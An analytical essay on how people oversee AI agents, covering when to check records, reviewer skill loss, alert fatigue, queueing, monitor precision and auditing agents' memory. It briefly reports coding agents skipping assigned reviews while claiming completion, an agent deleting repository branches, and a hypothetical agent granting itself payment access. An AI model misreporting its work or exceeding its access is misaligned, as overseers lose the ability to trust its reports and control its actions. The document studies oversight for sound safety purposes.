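Neville Moray, a psychologist who studied how people monitor machinery, objected to much of this research. Moray argued that missing a failure doesn't prove someone was complacent, because a person who checks every instrument as often as they should will sometimes be looking at a different one when something fails. To show complacency, a researcher has to work out how often the person should look and then show that they looked less often.

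The flight simulator experiment is open to this objection. The researchers told participants to focus on steering and fuel because the software would handle the meters, but also to watch for malfunctions that the software missed. Someone who largely ignored the meters was still following the first of these instructions.

A simple rule for when to check a record follows from the same idea:

check when fault probability × hit rate × loss avoided > cost of checking

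Suppose 1% of the payments an agent makes are wrong, a reviewer notices 70% of the wrong ones, and catching one saves $2,000. Checking a payment is then worth $14 on average. A ten-minute check costs $10 if the reviewer's time costs $60 an hour, so the reviewer should check. If the agent improves until only 0.1% of its payments are wrong, the same check is worth $1.40. The reviewer should then check only payments where catching an error would save more than about $14,000.

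The rule also justifies checking less when the reviewer is bad at catching errors. If the reviewer notices only 40% of the wrong payments, a check is worth $8, less than it costs, even at the original error rate. But the company would do better to find a way of checking that works.

People can check less without making the whole arrangement less safe. If software catches 9 of every 16 malfunctions and a person catches 80% of the rest, together they catch 91%. If the software catches 14 of every 16, a person who catches only 30% of the rest brings the total to the same 91%. The two pairs are equally safe, although the second person looks negligent. For the same reason, the 93% approval rate that Anthropic has reported for its coding agent's permission requests is not evidence of carelessness on its own, since most of the requests may have been harmless.

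The rule's weak point is the fault probability, which a reviewer learns mostly by checking. *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids* describes how an automated aid can become less reliable without any alert, so operators have to infer the change from sparse and partly random errors. Suppose a reviewer who used to check everything now checks 20 payments a week, and an update to the agent raises its error rate from 0.1% back to 1%. With a hit rate of 70%, the reviewer will take about seven weeks on average to find the first wrong payment, and one wrong payment hardly proves that the error rate has changed. Some checking is therefore worth doing even when it fails the rule, to keep the estimated fault probability up to date.

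The person who decides how much to check may also not be the one who loses money when an error gets through. A reviewer with a deadline saves ten minutes by skipping a check, but the company or a customer loses the money if the payment is wrong. Checking less can therefore be rational for the reviewer even when it is bad for the people who bear the loss.

How people behave can help distinguish a sensible reduction in checking from neglect. Someone who has sensibly cut back should check more when the stakes rise or the system gets worse. They should also know what they have left unchecked and be less sure of it. In the simulator experiment, people whose software missed seven of 16 malfunctions had much more reason to watch the meters than people whose software missed two, but they don't seem to have done any better, which counts against a sensible reduction. The participants did not rate their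 confidence, but those in a recent study of coding agents did.

### Thirty-six people and a coding agent

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, asked 36 people with at least basic Python skills to write six short functions with the help of a coding agent. The researchers controlled what the agent produced. Its code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it had a defect that made the automatic checks fail, and a comment explained the problem. In the last two, it passed the checks but had a silent defect. The researchers told participants that the checks covered only basic functionality. Participants could read the code, edit it, run it on their own examples or question the agent.

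One participant never started their last silent-defect task, which left 71 attempts. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of them, or 39%.

| How far participants got | Attempts (of 71) |
|---|---|
| Did anything beyond the required checks | 65 |
| Examined a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect from that evidence | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |
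| Fixed it in some other way, such as by reading the code | 2 |

In one task, the agent had to add up a customer's charges, and its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge might not expose this error. A participant who entered a charge and an equal refund would see it at once, because the balance should have been zero.

Almost everyone checked in some way. Most of the failures came from checks that could not have found the defect, such as asking the agent to "check" its code without saying what to look for. In five attempts, participants had the evidence on the screen and did not recognise it. These five attempts are the study's closest examples of automation bias, although the participants may instead have misunderstood the output.

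Wang and colleagues found that the evidence is often already in the transcript, so a reader does not have to invent the test with the refund. The reader still has to realise that refunds matter.

Participants' confidence is the best evidence that this reduction in checking was not sensible. They failed to fix a silent defect in 43 attempts, and in 34 of those they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at four or five out of five. Someone who had knowingly skipped a check should have been less sure.

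Some participants, however, deliberately checked less. One said that "these tasks felt low stakes" and that a serious task would have got more attention, which is consistent with the rule. Before the experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues also interviewed 12 regular AI users. Some described knowingly skipping checks on unimportant work, while others realised only afterwards that they had stopped paying attention. One who skipped checks knowingly called it "more of a discipline problem". Both behaviours are probably common, and an observer who sees only the missed defect can't tell them apart.

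The experiment tests complacency only indirectly, because the agent's first attempt was wrong in four of the six tasks, so it was never "usually right". Participants still missed most of the silent defects. The study did not test whether they would have done even worse with an agent that had succeeded a hundred times in a row.

Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a task with a visible failure, but only one of 11 when one correct task came in between. This hints that a single success was enough to undo the warning effect of a visible failure. But the second figure comes from only six people, and the overall success rate was almost the same whether the silent defect came before the visible failure (39%) or after it (40%). The defects also varied greatly in difficulty, with success rates from 8% to 75% depending on the task, though the difference between the two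 sequences remained after an adjustment for this.

Feedback seems to have had a larger effect. After the first three tasks, the researchers showed participants how their solutions had performed. The share of silent defects that participants fixed then rose from 28% to 51%. The rate of extra checks stayed at about 92% in both rounds, but participants got better at recognising defects. At least one had begun to suspect a trap, and practice may also explain part of the improvement. Reviewers of real agents seldom get feedback like this.

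The study also gives some guidance on measuring how carefully people review. Participants' confidence was nearly useless for this. Their ratings of their own thoroughness were better, but only for comparing a person with themselves. The 16 people who fixed one silent defect and missed the other rated their checking 0.93 points higher, on a five-point scale, for the one they fixed. Participants also spent nearly twice as long on tasks where they caught the defect, 10.8 minutes against 5.8, though some of that time presumably went on fixing it. They spent a smaller share of their time typing on those tasks, so counting a reviewer's clicks and messages would be a poor way for a company to measure careful review.

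### Shortcuts among experienced developers

Most of these 36 people rated their Python as intermediate, and none of them had to use or maintain the code afterwards. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 developers who used agents in their jobs. Twelve used them every day, and 13 had been programming for at least seven years.

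These developers did much of their oversight before the agent had written anything, by setting limits on it and working out a plan with it. They then watched some of the work as it happened and reviewed the result. This early oversight may be a sensible use of time, because a developer who forbids an agent to touch user accounts does not need to search its transcripts for renamed accounts.

The developers found it hard to review code they hadn't written, and some treated passing tests as a guarantee that it was correct. The silent defects in the experiment were designed so that this shortcut would miss them. Some also treated the agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, according to a later paper that Passi co-wrote. The plan is far shorter than the transcript, but it is written before anything has gone wrong. The agent in the simulated company might have planned to ask Alex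 Turner for the repository, and a reviewer who read only the plan would have found nothing to object to.

Dhanorkar and colleagues conclude that developers aim for efficient rather than perfect oversight, as Moray would expect of sensible people. The interviews can't show whether the developers judged correctly how much checking to skip, because nobody counted the faults they missed. Twelve of the 17 interviewees worked for the same large technology company as the researchers, so the shortcuts may be more or less common elsewhere.

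Several participants in the experiment took another shortcut and asked the agent to check its own work. Wang and colleagues cite a study in which coding agents skipped files they had been told to review in 68% of runs. In 80% of those runs, the agent either claimed its review was complete or did not disclose that it had skipped files. A separate AI monitor may be more dependable, but people can also trust its verdict too much.

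### Losing the skill to check

The discussion so far has been about reviewers who could find a fault if they looked properly. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge questioned whether people can do this in "Ironies of Automation", a paper about people who supervise automated industrial processes.

Bainbridge (1983) begins with a person having to take over when automation fails. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new level smoothly, with very few actions. An inexperienced one overshoots, corrects too far and leaves the process oscillating around the target. These skills deteriorate without use, so an experienced operator who has spent years watching the automation may have become an inexperienced one. The operator also takes over when something is already wrong and the situation calls for unusual actions, so the job demands more skill than before even though the operator has had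 less practice.

Another of Bainbridge's ironies is that designers automate whatever is easy to automate and leave people with the rest, which can be an arbitrary collection of tasks with little support for doing them. Reviewing agents' records is somewhat similar, because companies automate the work and keep people for the judgements they do not trust the agent to make.

A transcript reviewer needs to diagnose faults, which Bainbridge treats as a cognitive skill, separate from manual skill. Dissanayake and colleagues' results suggest that this skill matters a good deal. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, but the trend is in the expected direction. People who often delegated work to AI agents were not detectably better at finding the agents' mistakes. If using agents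 makes programmers worse at programming, it will probably make them worse at reviewing agents' code too.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that this is already happening. They say that "oversight degrades the overseer", and that the way companies now build and deploy agents worsens the decline. They also warn of a feedback loop. Developers train models partly on human feedback, so if overseers' judgement declines, the next models may learn from worse feedback.

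Mitchell and colleagues' position paper takes its evidence from other people's studies. They cite research in several fields that found declining expertise, weaker critical thinking and poorer recognition of abnormalities among people who used AI or other automation for long periods. They also cite early evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Other studies show that people take a fluent style or the presence of citations as a sign that an answer is accurate. For coding agents, they rely heavily on the same 17 interviews, in which developers described feeling distant from the code they had to review. The two papers share an author, so they should not count as two independent findings.

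This evidence suggests that people lose skills when they hand over work, as Bainbridge predicted, but it does not show that reviewing the work causes the loss. Somebody who spends all day looking for faults in transcripts is at least practising that skill, and participants in the coding experiment got better at it within a single session once they had seen their results. A developer who stops writing code and only glances at what the agent produces is at greater risk, because they practise neither coding nor finding faults.

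Skill loss also takes time. In a separate experiment in the 1992 report, Parasuraman and colleagues had software take over one of three flight tasks for ten minutes and then give it back, and they found no sign that people had become worse at it. But the worry is that people lose skills over months and years, and experiments of an hour or two provide little evidence about that.

Mitchell and colleagues want developers to build deliberate pauses into agents and help users regain their understanding of what an agent is doing. They also want employers to rotate reviewers, train them to recognise fatigue and preserve their professional skills. In the older research, *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* treats it as well established that returning control to the operator from time to time can prevent complacency. For a reviewer, this would mean regularly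 doing some of the agent's tasks by hand, which should also help maintain skill.

The remedy takes time away from reading. A reviewer who spends one day in five on such tasks reads a fifth less, so their hit rate has to rise by a quarter, for example from 40% to 50%, to catch as many faults as before. The gap between intermediate and advanced programmers in the coding experiment was larger than that, but the advanced programmers presumably took years to build their skill. If a reviewer is already skilled, the day of practice has to prevent an equivalent loss of skill, which may be too gradual for anyone to notice.

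## Alerts, approval requests and overloaded reviewers

Nobody can read a million transcripts, so a company may use a monitor to pick out the suspicious ones, or have its agents ask permission before they do anything risky. People then deal only with the alerts and requests. But most of these are unimportant, and people start to respond to them less, a decline known as alert fatigue.

### Why most alerts are false

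Suppose a company's agents produce 1,000,000 transcripts, of which 10 are faulty. A monitor with a hit rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 0.5% flags nine of the faulty transcripts and about 5,000 of the others. Its precision is just under 0.2%, or one real fault in about 557 flags. Its false alarm rate is a tenth of the reviewer's in the earlier precision table, but faults here are 100 times rarer than in that table's rarest case.

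If each flag takes ten minutes to check, checking them all takes about 835 hours, or 93 hours for each real fault found. Raising the hit rate to 100% would barely help, because it would add only one true flag. For half the flags to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall from one in 200 to about one in 111,000.

People who overlook this commit the base-rate fallacy. They might assume that a flag is 90% likely to be right because the monitor catches 90% of faults. Stefan Axelsson applied the idea in 2000 to software that detects network intruders, and *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) returns to it. According to *Cry Wolf* (2020), often more than 95% of the alarms from such software are false, which leaves security analysts with hundreds or thousands of false alarms to check.

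The person who checks the monitor's flags is also looking for something rare. If that person misses 30% of the real faults flagged, as people did with rare targets in the baggage experiment, the company catches about six of the original ten.

### Repetition or overload

The best evidence on alert fatigue comes from medicine, where prescribing software warns doctors about allergies and harmful drug interactions. Doctors can override a warning and prescribe the drug anyway. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* found that doctors at one hospital overrode 92% of 7,098 interaction alerts. It also notes that override rates have stayed high for 20 years.

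One explanation is habituation, in which people respond less to an alert the more often they see it. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes how overriding alerts can become automatic after many false ones, so that doctors miss those that matter. Another is overload, in which people have too many alerts and too little time to work out which are important. If habituation is to blame, a hospital could retire old alerts or change how they look, whereas overload calls for removing useless alerts or reducing the workload.

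*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) tested both explanations with three and a half years of records from 112 doctors and nurse practitioners in and around New York. Their software showed drug alerts and reminders about recommended care, such as vaccines and cancer screening. A typical clinician received more than 4,000 reminders a year and accepted about a fifth of them. Clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of the drug alerts, which left little room to measure a decline, so the reminders are more informative.

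For each extra reminder per appointment, a clinician was 30% less likely to accept any given one. Acceptance also fell by 10% with each rise of five percentage points in the share of reminders that were repeats, meaning that the same clinician had already seen the reminder for the same patient that year. The number of patients and appointments that clinicians had in a year made no difference to how often they accepted reminders.

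Ancker and colleagues tested for habituation by following six newly introduced reminders, and found that acceptance did not decline over time. They conclude that the results support overload as the explanation. However, they found no effect of workload itself, so the problem seems to be having to attend to several alerts at once, especially when some are useless.

The study doesn't rule out habituation, because the clinicians had already seen thousands of other reminders and may have grown used to reminders in general before the six new ones appeared. The effect of repeats is also hard to interpret. A doctor who had a good reason to decline a reminder in March will probably decline it again in June for the same reason, and that second refusal wouldn't be a sign of habituation or overload.

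Other studies also disagree with each other. Ancker and colleagues cite one in which doctors' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks, which is consistent with habituation. They also cite a review that found no relationship across studies between the number of alerts and the share that doctors overrode.

Some alerts keep working for years. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers a warning about painkillers for patients whose genes affect how they break these drugs down. Doctors accepted between 60% and 66% of the warnings every year from 2020 to 2024. They accepted only 40% for patients who had taken such a painkiller before, and the published counts imply about 96% for everyone else. Doctors were evidently considering the patient, and many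 may have reasoned that someone who had already tolerated the drug could have it again. Only 2,361 of these warnings appeared in five years, so few doctors can have grown tired of them.

*Cry Wolf* cites research showing that people perform worse when real events are rare and false alarms are common, but notes that few quantitative experiments have tested security analysts.

Permission requests from a coding agent arrive in clusters, and many are repeats. These are the conditions under which people did worst in Ancker and colleagues' study. A developer who has approved the same test command 20 times has good reason to approve it again, but may not notice when the twenty-first command also deletes a folder.

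### Fewer and better-targeted alerts

A trial in nine Dutch intensive care units tested limiting alerts to high-risk drug combinations. The units switched to the new alerts at different times, in random order, so researchers could compare patients before and after each switch. *Drug–drug interactions in critically ill patients* reports that among 9,887 patients, the number of high-risk combinations given fell by 12–14%. Patients also spent less time in intensive care, and staff more often monitored the high-risk combinations they did give.

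This is good evidence for well-chosen alerts, because it measures what happened to patients instead of how often doctors clicked "accept". It is weaker evidence that cutting the number of alerts helps, because only five of the nine units had used interaction alerts before. The other four went from no alerts to a few.

An alert's timing can matter as well as its relevance. Staff interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* described quickly dismissing alerts that appeared as they opened a patient's chart, because they had opened it to do something else. One participant had stopped relying on the hospital's ineffective alerts and so felt no fatigue from them. A company that asks its reviewers whether they feel tired of alerts could therefore be reassured by people who ignore them.

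People may switch off alerts that become too annoying. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* reviews 48 studies of alerts from patient monitors. Thirty of the studies found mainly negative effects and 14 positive ones. In some, staff disabled or avoided alarms because earlier ones had worn nurses out.

Removing alerts can also hide real faults. Security teams often silence false alarms by adding exceptions to their detection rules, and *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) finds that these exceptions accumulate and persist. An exception is easier to keep than to remove, because removing it brings the false alarms back at once, whereas nobody may ever learn what it hid if it stays. An exception for an agent's harmless behavior today could hide a fault after the next update.

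Reducing the number of alerts can still be worthwhile even if the monitor misses more real faults. Suppose the company with a million transcripts adjusts its monitor so that it raises only 500 false flags but flags eight of the ten faults instead of nine. The time needed to check the flags falls from 835 hours to about 85. The company will catch as many faults as before if the share of flagged faults that the reviewer recognizes rises by only an eighth, for example from 60% to 67.5%, and more if it rises further.

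### What a 93% acceptance rate means

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks for permission by default before it runs commands or changes files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of these requests. It also describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users can avoid the requests by confining the agent to a sandbox, where it can do little damage, or by turning the requests off. Anthropic now also offers a classifier that decides for them.

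A 93% acceptance rate is not evidence of carelessness on its own. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 20 are dangerous, and two users each accept 93% of the requests. One user refuses 18 of the dangerous requests and 52 harmless ones that weren't what they wanted. The other refuses 70 requests at random, which on average include one or two of the dangerous ones.

An overall override rate combines appropriate overrides with mistaken ones. According to *Drug–drug interactions in critically ill patients*, intensive care doctors override about 90% of drug interaction alerts, and 84% of those overrides seem appropriate because the interaction is minor. Out of 100 alerts, then, doctors seem to rightly override about 76, wrongly override about 14 and accept 10, so they wrongly dismiss more alerts than they accept.

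To find out whether users are paying attention, a company could plant requests that they should refuse and measure how often they refuse them, as airports do with images of fake threats. *SAIBERSOC* (2020) describes a similar test for security teams, in which researchers inject known attacks and score the analysts' reports. The test gives separate scores for identifying an attack and for investigating it, since false alerts might affect only one of these. For a coding agent, the planted requests would have to look dangerous but do no harm if the user approved them.

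Signal detection theory can distinguish the two users in the example, who both refuse 5–7% of the harmless requests. The careful user refuses 90% of the dangerous ones, which gives a d′ of about 2.9, while the random user has a d′ of zero.

Even without planting requests, a company could compare how quickly and how often users approve requests at different levels of risk. Deletions, for example, are riskier than routine tests. In one case from Anthropic's incident log, an agent misinterpreted an instruction and deleted remote branches of a code repository, which are shared copies of work in progress. If users approve deletions as quickly and as often as routine tests, they are probably not reading the requests. A single approval rate for all requests can't reveal this. It also leaves out users who have turned the requests off, who may be the ones most tired of them.

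### How queues grow

An alert about a finished run can wait, but an agent that has asked for permission may have to stop until someone answers. How long it waits depends on how busy the reviewer is. In the simplest queueing model, requests arrive at random and one reviewer handles them in order, taking a variable amount of time over each. If the reviewer can complete μ requests an hour and λ arrive, the average time from request to decision, in hours, is:

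average time in the system = 1/(μ − λ)

A reviewer who needs six minutes per request on average can handle 10 an hour.

| Requests per hour | Share of time the reviewer is busy | Average time to a decision | Average requests outstanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 12 minutes | 1 |
| 8 | 80% | 30 minutes | 4 |
| 9 | 90% | 1 hour | 9 |
| 9.5 | 95% | 2 hours | 19 |
| 9.9 | 99% | 10 hours | 99 |

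When arrivals rise 19%, from 8 to 9.5 requests an hour, the average time to a decision quadruples from 30 minutes to two hours. The reviewer still has enough time on average, but requests come in bursts, and a reviewer who is busy 95% of the time has little slack to catch up. At 10 or more requests an hour, the queue grows without limit, like the reading backlog described earlier.

These are long-run averages, so a reviewer who starts each morning with an empty queue would never see the ten-hour wait in the last row. But real requests may arrive in larger bursts than the model assumes, particularly if one person supervises several agents, which would lengthen the waits. Reid and colleagues list oversight that saturates faster than people can intervene as one of the failures multi-agent systems can produce.

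The same formula shows why reviewers are tempted to hurry. At 9.5 requests an hour, reducing the time spent on each from six minutes to five cuts the average time to a decision from two hours to 24 minutes. Everyone waiting for an agent will notice the shorter wait, but it may take months for anyone to detect a fall in the reviewer's hit rate.

Adding a second reviewer would shorten the wait even more. If two people share the queue and each still takes six minutes per request, the average time to a decision falls to about eight minutes. But each reviewer is then idle for just over half the time, so their employer may be tempted to give them more agents to supervise.

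### Turan's simulation of a tired reviewer

If reviewers get worse as requests pile up, sending them more requests could make an agent less safe. Turan (2026) simulates this in *Oversight Has a Capacity*. A program called a guard gives each action an agent proposes a risk score from 0 to 100. It allows actions that score below a threshold and escalates the rest to a person, so it escalates more actions when the threshold is lower.

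Turan wrote and labelled 125 actions, many of them deliberately difficult. Of these, 42 were safe, 52 needed approval and 31 should have been blocked. The simulation counts the 83 actions in the last two groups as dangerous. A dangerous action gets through if the guard allows it, or if the guard escalates it and the reviewer misses it.

The simulated reviewer is perfect up to a certain number of reviews, the capacity C, and then gets steadily worse. After ℓ reviews, the reviewer's reliability is:

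r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

A reviewer with a capacity of 25 catches every dangerous action in the first 25 reviews. Reliability then falls by two percentage points with each review until it reaches 20% at the 65th, where it stays. If the guard escalates all 125 actions, the reviewer is only 20% reliable for nearly half of them.

| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share to escalate | Danger let through at that share | Danger let through if everything is escalated |
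|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

At a capacity of 25, escalating everything lets through 57% of the dangerous actions, while escalating 64% lets through 42%. Escalating too little is also unsafe, because the guard itself then allows more of the dangerous actions.

Turan acknowledges assuming the fatigue curve rather than measuring it, and the simulation involved no human reviewers. A different curve could change the safest share of escalations or remove the effect. The English mammography experts showed no fall in cancer detection over as many as 200 women's images, whereas Turan's simulated reviewer with a capacity of 25 would have been missing 80% of dangerous actions well before its 200th review. People who click through permission requests may tire faster than radiologists, but nobody has measured how quickly they tire.

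The result also depends on the order in which the reviewer handles requests. Extra escalations do harm because they tire the reviewer before some of the dangerous actions arrive. If the reviewer took the highest-scoring actions first, lowering the threshold would only add actions to the end of the queue. The reviewer would catch just as many dangerous actions earlier in the queue, and at least 20% of any at the end, so escalating everything could never be worse than escalating less. A company may therefore gain as much from sorting its queue as from shortening it. Sorting is easier for finished transcripts than for live permission requests, where the agent is waiting for an answer.

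The mix of actions in Turan's simulation is also unrealistic. Two thirds were dangerous, while real permission requests are presumably mostly harmless, so a reviewer who saw every real request would spend much more attention on ones that didn't need it. Turan's percentages are therefore a poor guide to any real system. But the simulation does show that a company can't assume more escalation is safer without knowing how its reviewers cope with the load.

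### The FBI and the Fort Hood messages

On 5 November 2009, Nidal Hasan, a US Army psychiatrist, killed 13 people at Fort Hood, an army base in Texas. Over the previous year, the FBI had read 16 messages from Hasan to Anwar al-Awlaki, a radical cleric it was investigating, and al-Awlaki's two replies. The FBI's director asked William Webster, a former head of the bureau, to find out what had gone wrong. The Webster Commission's final report is an unusually detailed account of people trying to keep up with a growing record.

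An agent and an analyst in San Diego had to read the documents the FBI collected in the al-Awlaki investigation. The agent spent about three hours a day on this and the analyst about 40% of the working week. By the day of the shooting they had reviewed 29,041 documents, an average of 70 to 75 per working day, with peaks above 130. They had to make several decisions about each one, such as whether it was relevant and whether it needed translating. The analyst called it a "crushing volume".

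The commission cites a test in which volunteers, mostly law students, judged the relevance of about 21.5 documents an hour. At that pace, the agent would have reviewed about 65 documents in the three hours, slightly fewer than arrived on an average day and half the number that arrived on the busiest days. The volunteers agreed with earlier reviewers only 71% of the time. From this and similar research, the commission concludes that trained reviewers identify only about 75% of relevant documents.

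The two men in San Diego nevertheless read all 18 messages between them. The first, which asked about Muslim soldiers who had killed fellow soldiers, alarmed them, and on 7 January 2009 they asked the FBI's Washington office to look into Hasan. The agent had dismissed the second message as of no interest, but included it in the request after seeing it beside the first. Over the next five months, they read the other 16 messages without connecting them to the man they had already reported.

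Until February 2009, their software had no tool for linking a new message to earlier ones from the same person, so the agent relied on memory and notes and the analyst on a spreadsheet. Neither had recorded Hasan's name. Winter (2012), the commission's deputy chair, explained in a *Written Statement* to Congress that they had to read each message "in isolation", among nearly 8,000 documents. They read all of Hasan's messages, but reading them one at a time hid the pattern.

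In Washington, a supervisor took nearly 50 days to read San Diego's request and assign it, and the officer who received it took another 90 days to open it. The officer then spent four hours on the assessment, checked some databases and a limited set of army records, and concluded that Hasan was not involved in terrorism. The officer didn't know that the database holding the messages existed. By then it contained 12 more messages from Hasan and both of al-Awlaki's replies.

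A database search could have missed some of the messages. When the commission searched its full text for Hasan's email address, it found only nine of the 18, although a different type of search found them all. The commission also cites a 1985 study in which legal professionals searched 40,000 documents about a train accident. They thought they had found more than 75% of the relevant documents but had found about 20%, partly because the documents contained so many different words for the accident. An investigator who searches agents' logs for a known incident could be just as overconfident.

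The commission is inconsistent about how far workload explains all of this. It names workload among the main reasons that Washington's assessment was late, incomplete and rushed, yet four pages later it writes that it "cannot assess the role that workload played". The officer couldn't remember why the request had waited 90 days, which was the informal deadline for routine requests, so a shorter deadline might have helped even with the same workload. The commission also blames poor training and confusion over which office was responsible for Hasan.

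The commission had the benefit of hindsight, and none of the messages contained an overt threat. The Washington supervisor later said that the office would have opened a preliminary investigation if it had seen them all. The commission declined to speculate about whether this would have prevented the shooting.

After the shooting, the FBI added automatic linking and flagging of emails to its software. The commission also recommended formal deadlines for routine requests and quality checks on large document reviews. Automatic linking would be useful for agents' records too, because a fault can be spread over several sessions that each look harmless. For example, an agent might give itself access to a payment system in one session and use that access weeks later in another. A reviewer who sees only one of the transcripts may find nothing wrong.

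## Reviewing an agent's persistent memory

An agent that gives itself access to a payment system in one session and uses it weeks later has to retain that knowledge between sessions. It may do so through its persistent memory, which a reviewer can open without reading either transcript. Memory is usually much shorter than the transcripts behind it, so reviewing it may help people keep up with a busy agent. However, checking a memory store for contradictions can take weeks even if reading it takes an hour, and the reviewer may not be able to see all of it.

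### The life of an entry

Suppose a user tells an assistant in March that a colleague, Dana, approves invoices from the print shop. The assistant saves this as a memory entry. Later it merges this entry with others into "Dana approves invoices", which is shorter but too broad. When a new task arrives, a search retrieves the few entries that look most relevant and adds them to the text the model reads. In June the user mentions that Dana has changed jobs, so the assistant should revise or delete the entry.

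An error in memory can change what the agent does every time it retrieves the entry, whereas an error in a log does no harm until someone relies on it. If a wrong entry causes the assistant to send Dana the wrong invoices for a month, there may be dozens of faulty transcripts but only one entry to correct, which is a good reason to review memory.

Unlike a log, memory also keeps changing after someone has reviewed it. *A Life of Its Own* (Feng, Xiao and Shen, 2026) examines the code of twelve open-source projects, mostly AI companions and assistants. One assistant, Sentient, merges duplicate entries and resolves contradictions while the user is away. Another, OpenClaw, has an optional job that consolidates recent memories without notifying the user. If 5% of a store's entries change each week, about 40% of the entries a reviewer approved will have changed after ten weeks.

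The effect of a memory entry also depends on what the agent retrieves with it. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that suggested booking campsites automatically and never got a response from the user. Later the assistant had to handle a booking with a $95 non-refundable deposit. With the original memories, three language models all asked the user before booking. When the researchers added the old suggestion to memory, all three made the booking. When they also added a note that the user had not accepted the suggestion, two of the three went back to asking. A reviewer could correctly approve the entry as an accurate record of the assistant's proposal, and the agent could still misuse it.

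Retrieval can also leave out the context that makes an entry safe. In a memory system called A-Mem, an auditor could tell in 94% of cases from the stored entries whether the user had accepted a suggestion. The auditor could never tell from the entries that the agent retrieved, because a short reply such as "yes, do that" has too little in common with a later task for the search to find it.

*MEMAUDIT* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured the difference between stored and retrieved information more generally. Agents helped 50 simulated users, each with 31 hidden skills, preferences, experiences and other traits, and an AI model then tried to reconstruct these traits from the agents' memory. For three of the memory systems, the model scored 0.61 to 0.62 out of 1 when it could read the whole store, but 0.47 to 0.54 when it could read only the five entries that each system retrieved for a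 given question. Reading the whole store therefore shows what an agent might use, but not what it will retrieve for a particular task. The agents completed more than 99.8% of their tasks with or without memory, so completing tasks is no evidence that an agent's memory is sound.

### What stored entries get wrong

Some of the best evidence on real memories comes from ChatGPT. Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, analysed data from 80 users and found 2,050 memories, belonging to 65 of them. ChatGPT created 96% of these memories without a request in the user's message, though the researchers searched for phrases such as "remember" and "note that" and may have missed requests worded differently.

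OpenAI's policy allows this, but it leaves people to review entries they may not know exist. *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 18 Chinese users. Some believed that an AI system's memory lasted only as long as the conversation, so they would have had no reason to check it.

Dash and colleagues describe 84% of the memories as grounded in what users said, but the figure is the average share of a memory's words that also appear in the user's history, which included earlier memories. The overlap was 47% when they compared each memory only with the message that triggered it. Shared words also don't prove that an entry is right. One user asked for "bands like Nirvana", and ChatGPT stored that the user likes Nirvana, which is plausible but not what the user said.

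The researchers also ran a more informative test, in which the language model GPT-4o rated each memory against the user's history. It rated 77% as stated or paraphrased, 14% as logical inferences and 9% as weakly supported or unsupported. Some of the 9% may have come from uploaded files that GPT-4o could not see. Even if only one entry in a dozen lacks support, a reviewer would not have to read many entries to find one. Users who had any memories had about 32 on average, few enough to read in several minutes.

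An entry can also be true and still not belong in memory. GPT-4o classified 28% of the memories as containing personal data and 7% as containing especially sensitive kinds, most often about health. OpenAI says it trains ChatGPT not to remember sensitive information unless the user asks.

In an October 2026 audit, Chen and colleagues found an error that is harder to spot. They wrote artificial 18-session histories in which an assistant suggested standing arrangements. The user accepted some, ignored some, changed some later and limited others to certain situations. They then ran the histories through two open-source personal agents, Hermes and OpenJarvis, using two language models with each.

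The agents kept 22–65% of the ignored suggestions in memory, and they recorded 86–100% of those as confirmed information or facts about the user. Multiplying the two rates for each combination of agent and model shows that 19–63% of all ignored suggestions were recorded this way.

When the user had changed an arrangement, Hermes still held the outdated value in 27% of cases with one model and 47% with the other. OpenJarvis did so in at most 1% of cases, but when it stored an arrangement that had a limit, it kept the limit only 4–11% of the time, compared with 59–73% for Hermes. A reviewer would need to look mainly for outdated entries in Hermes and for missing limits in OpenJarvis.

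A false entry can look convincing. In one test with a different memory system, the assistant suggested choosing audiobooks narrated by their authors, and the user replied by asking when their passport would expire. The system recorded that the user preferred author-narrated audiobooks and had chosen one. A reviewer would have no reason to suspect that entry without reading the conversation.

Real conversations are less clear-cut than these artificial ones. In a sample of chatbot conversations, Chen and colleagues found that users explicitly accepted only 7% of the assistant's suggestions without conditions, implicitly accepted 41% by the way they carried on, and ignored 24%. Even a reviewer who opens such a conversation may be unable to tell whether the user agreed to a standing arrangement or only to the next step.

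### Why contradictions are hard to find

Entries that each look reasonable can contradict one another. To check every entry in a store of n entries against every other, a reviewer has to make this many comparisons:

pairs = n × (n − 1) / 2

| Entries | Pairs | Time at ten seconds a pair |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1,225 | 3.4 hours |
| 100 | 4,950 | 14 hours |
| 471 | 110,685 | 307 hours |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 1,388 hours |

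Ten times as many entries make about a hundred times as many pairs. A reviewer working six hours a day would need 231 working days to get through the last row.

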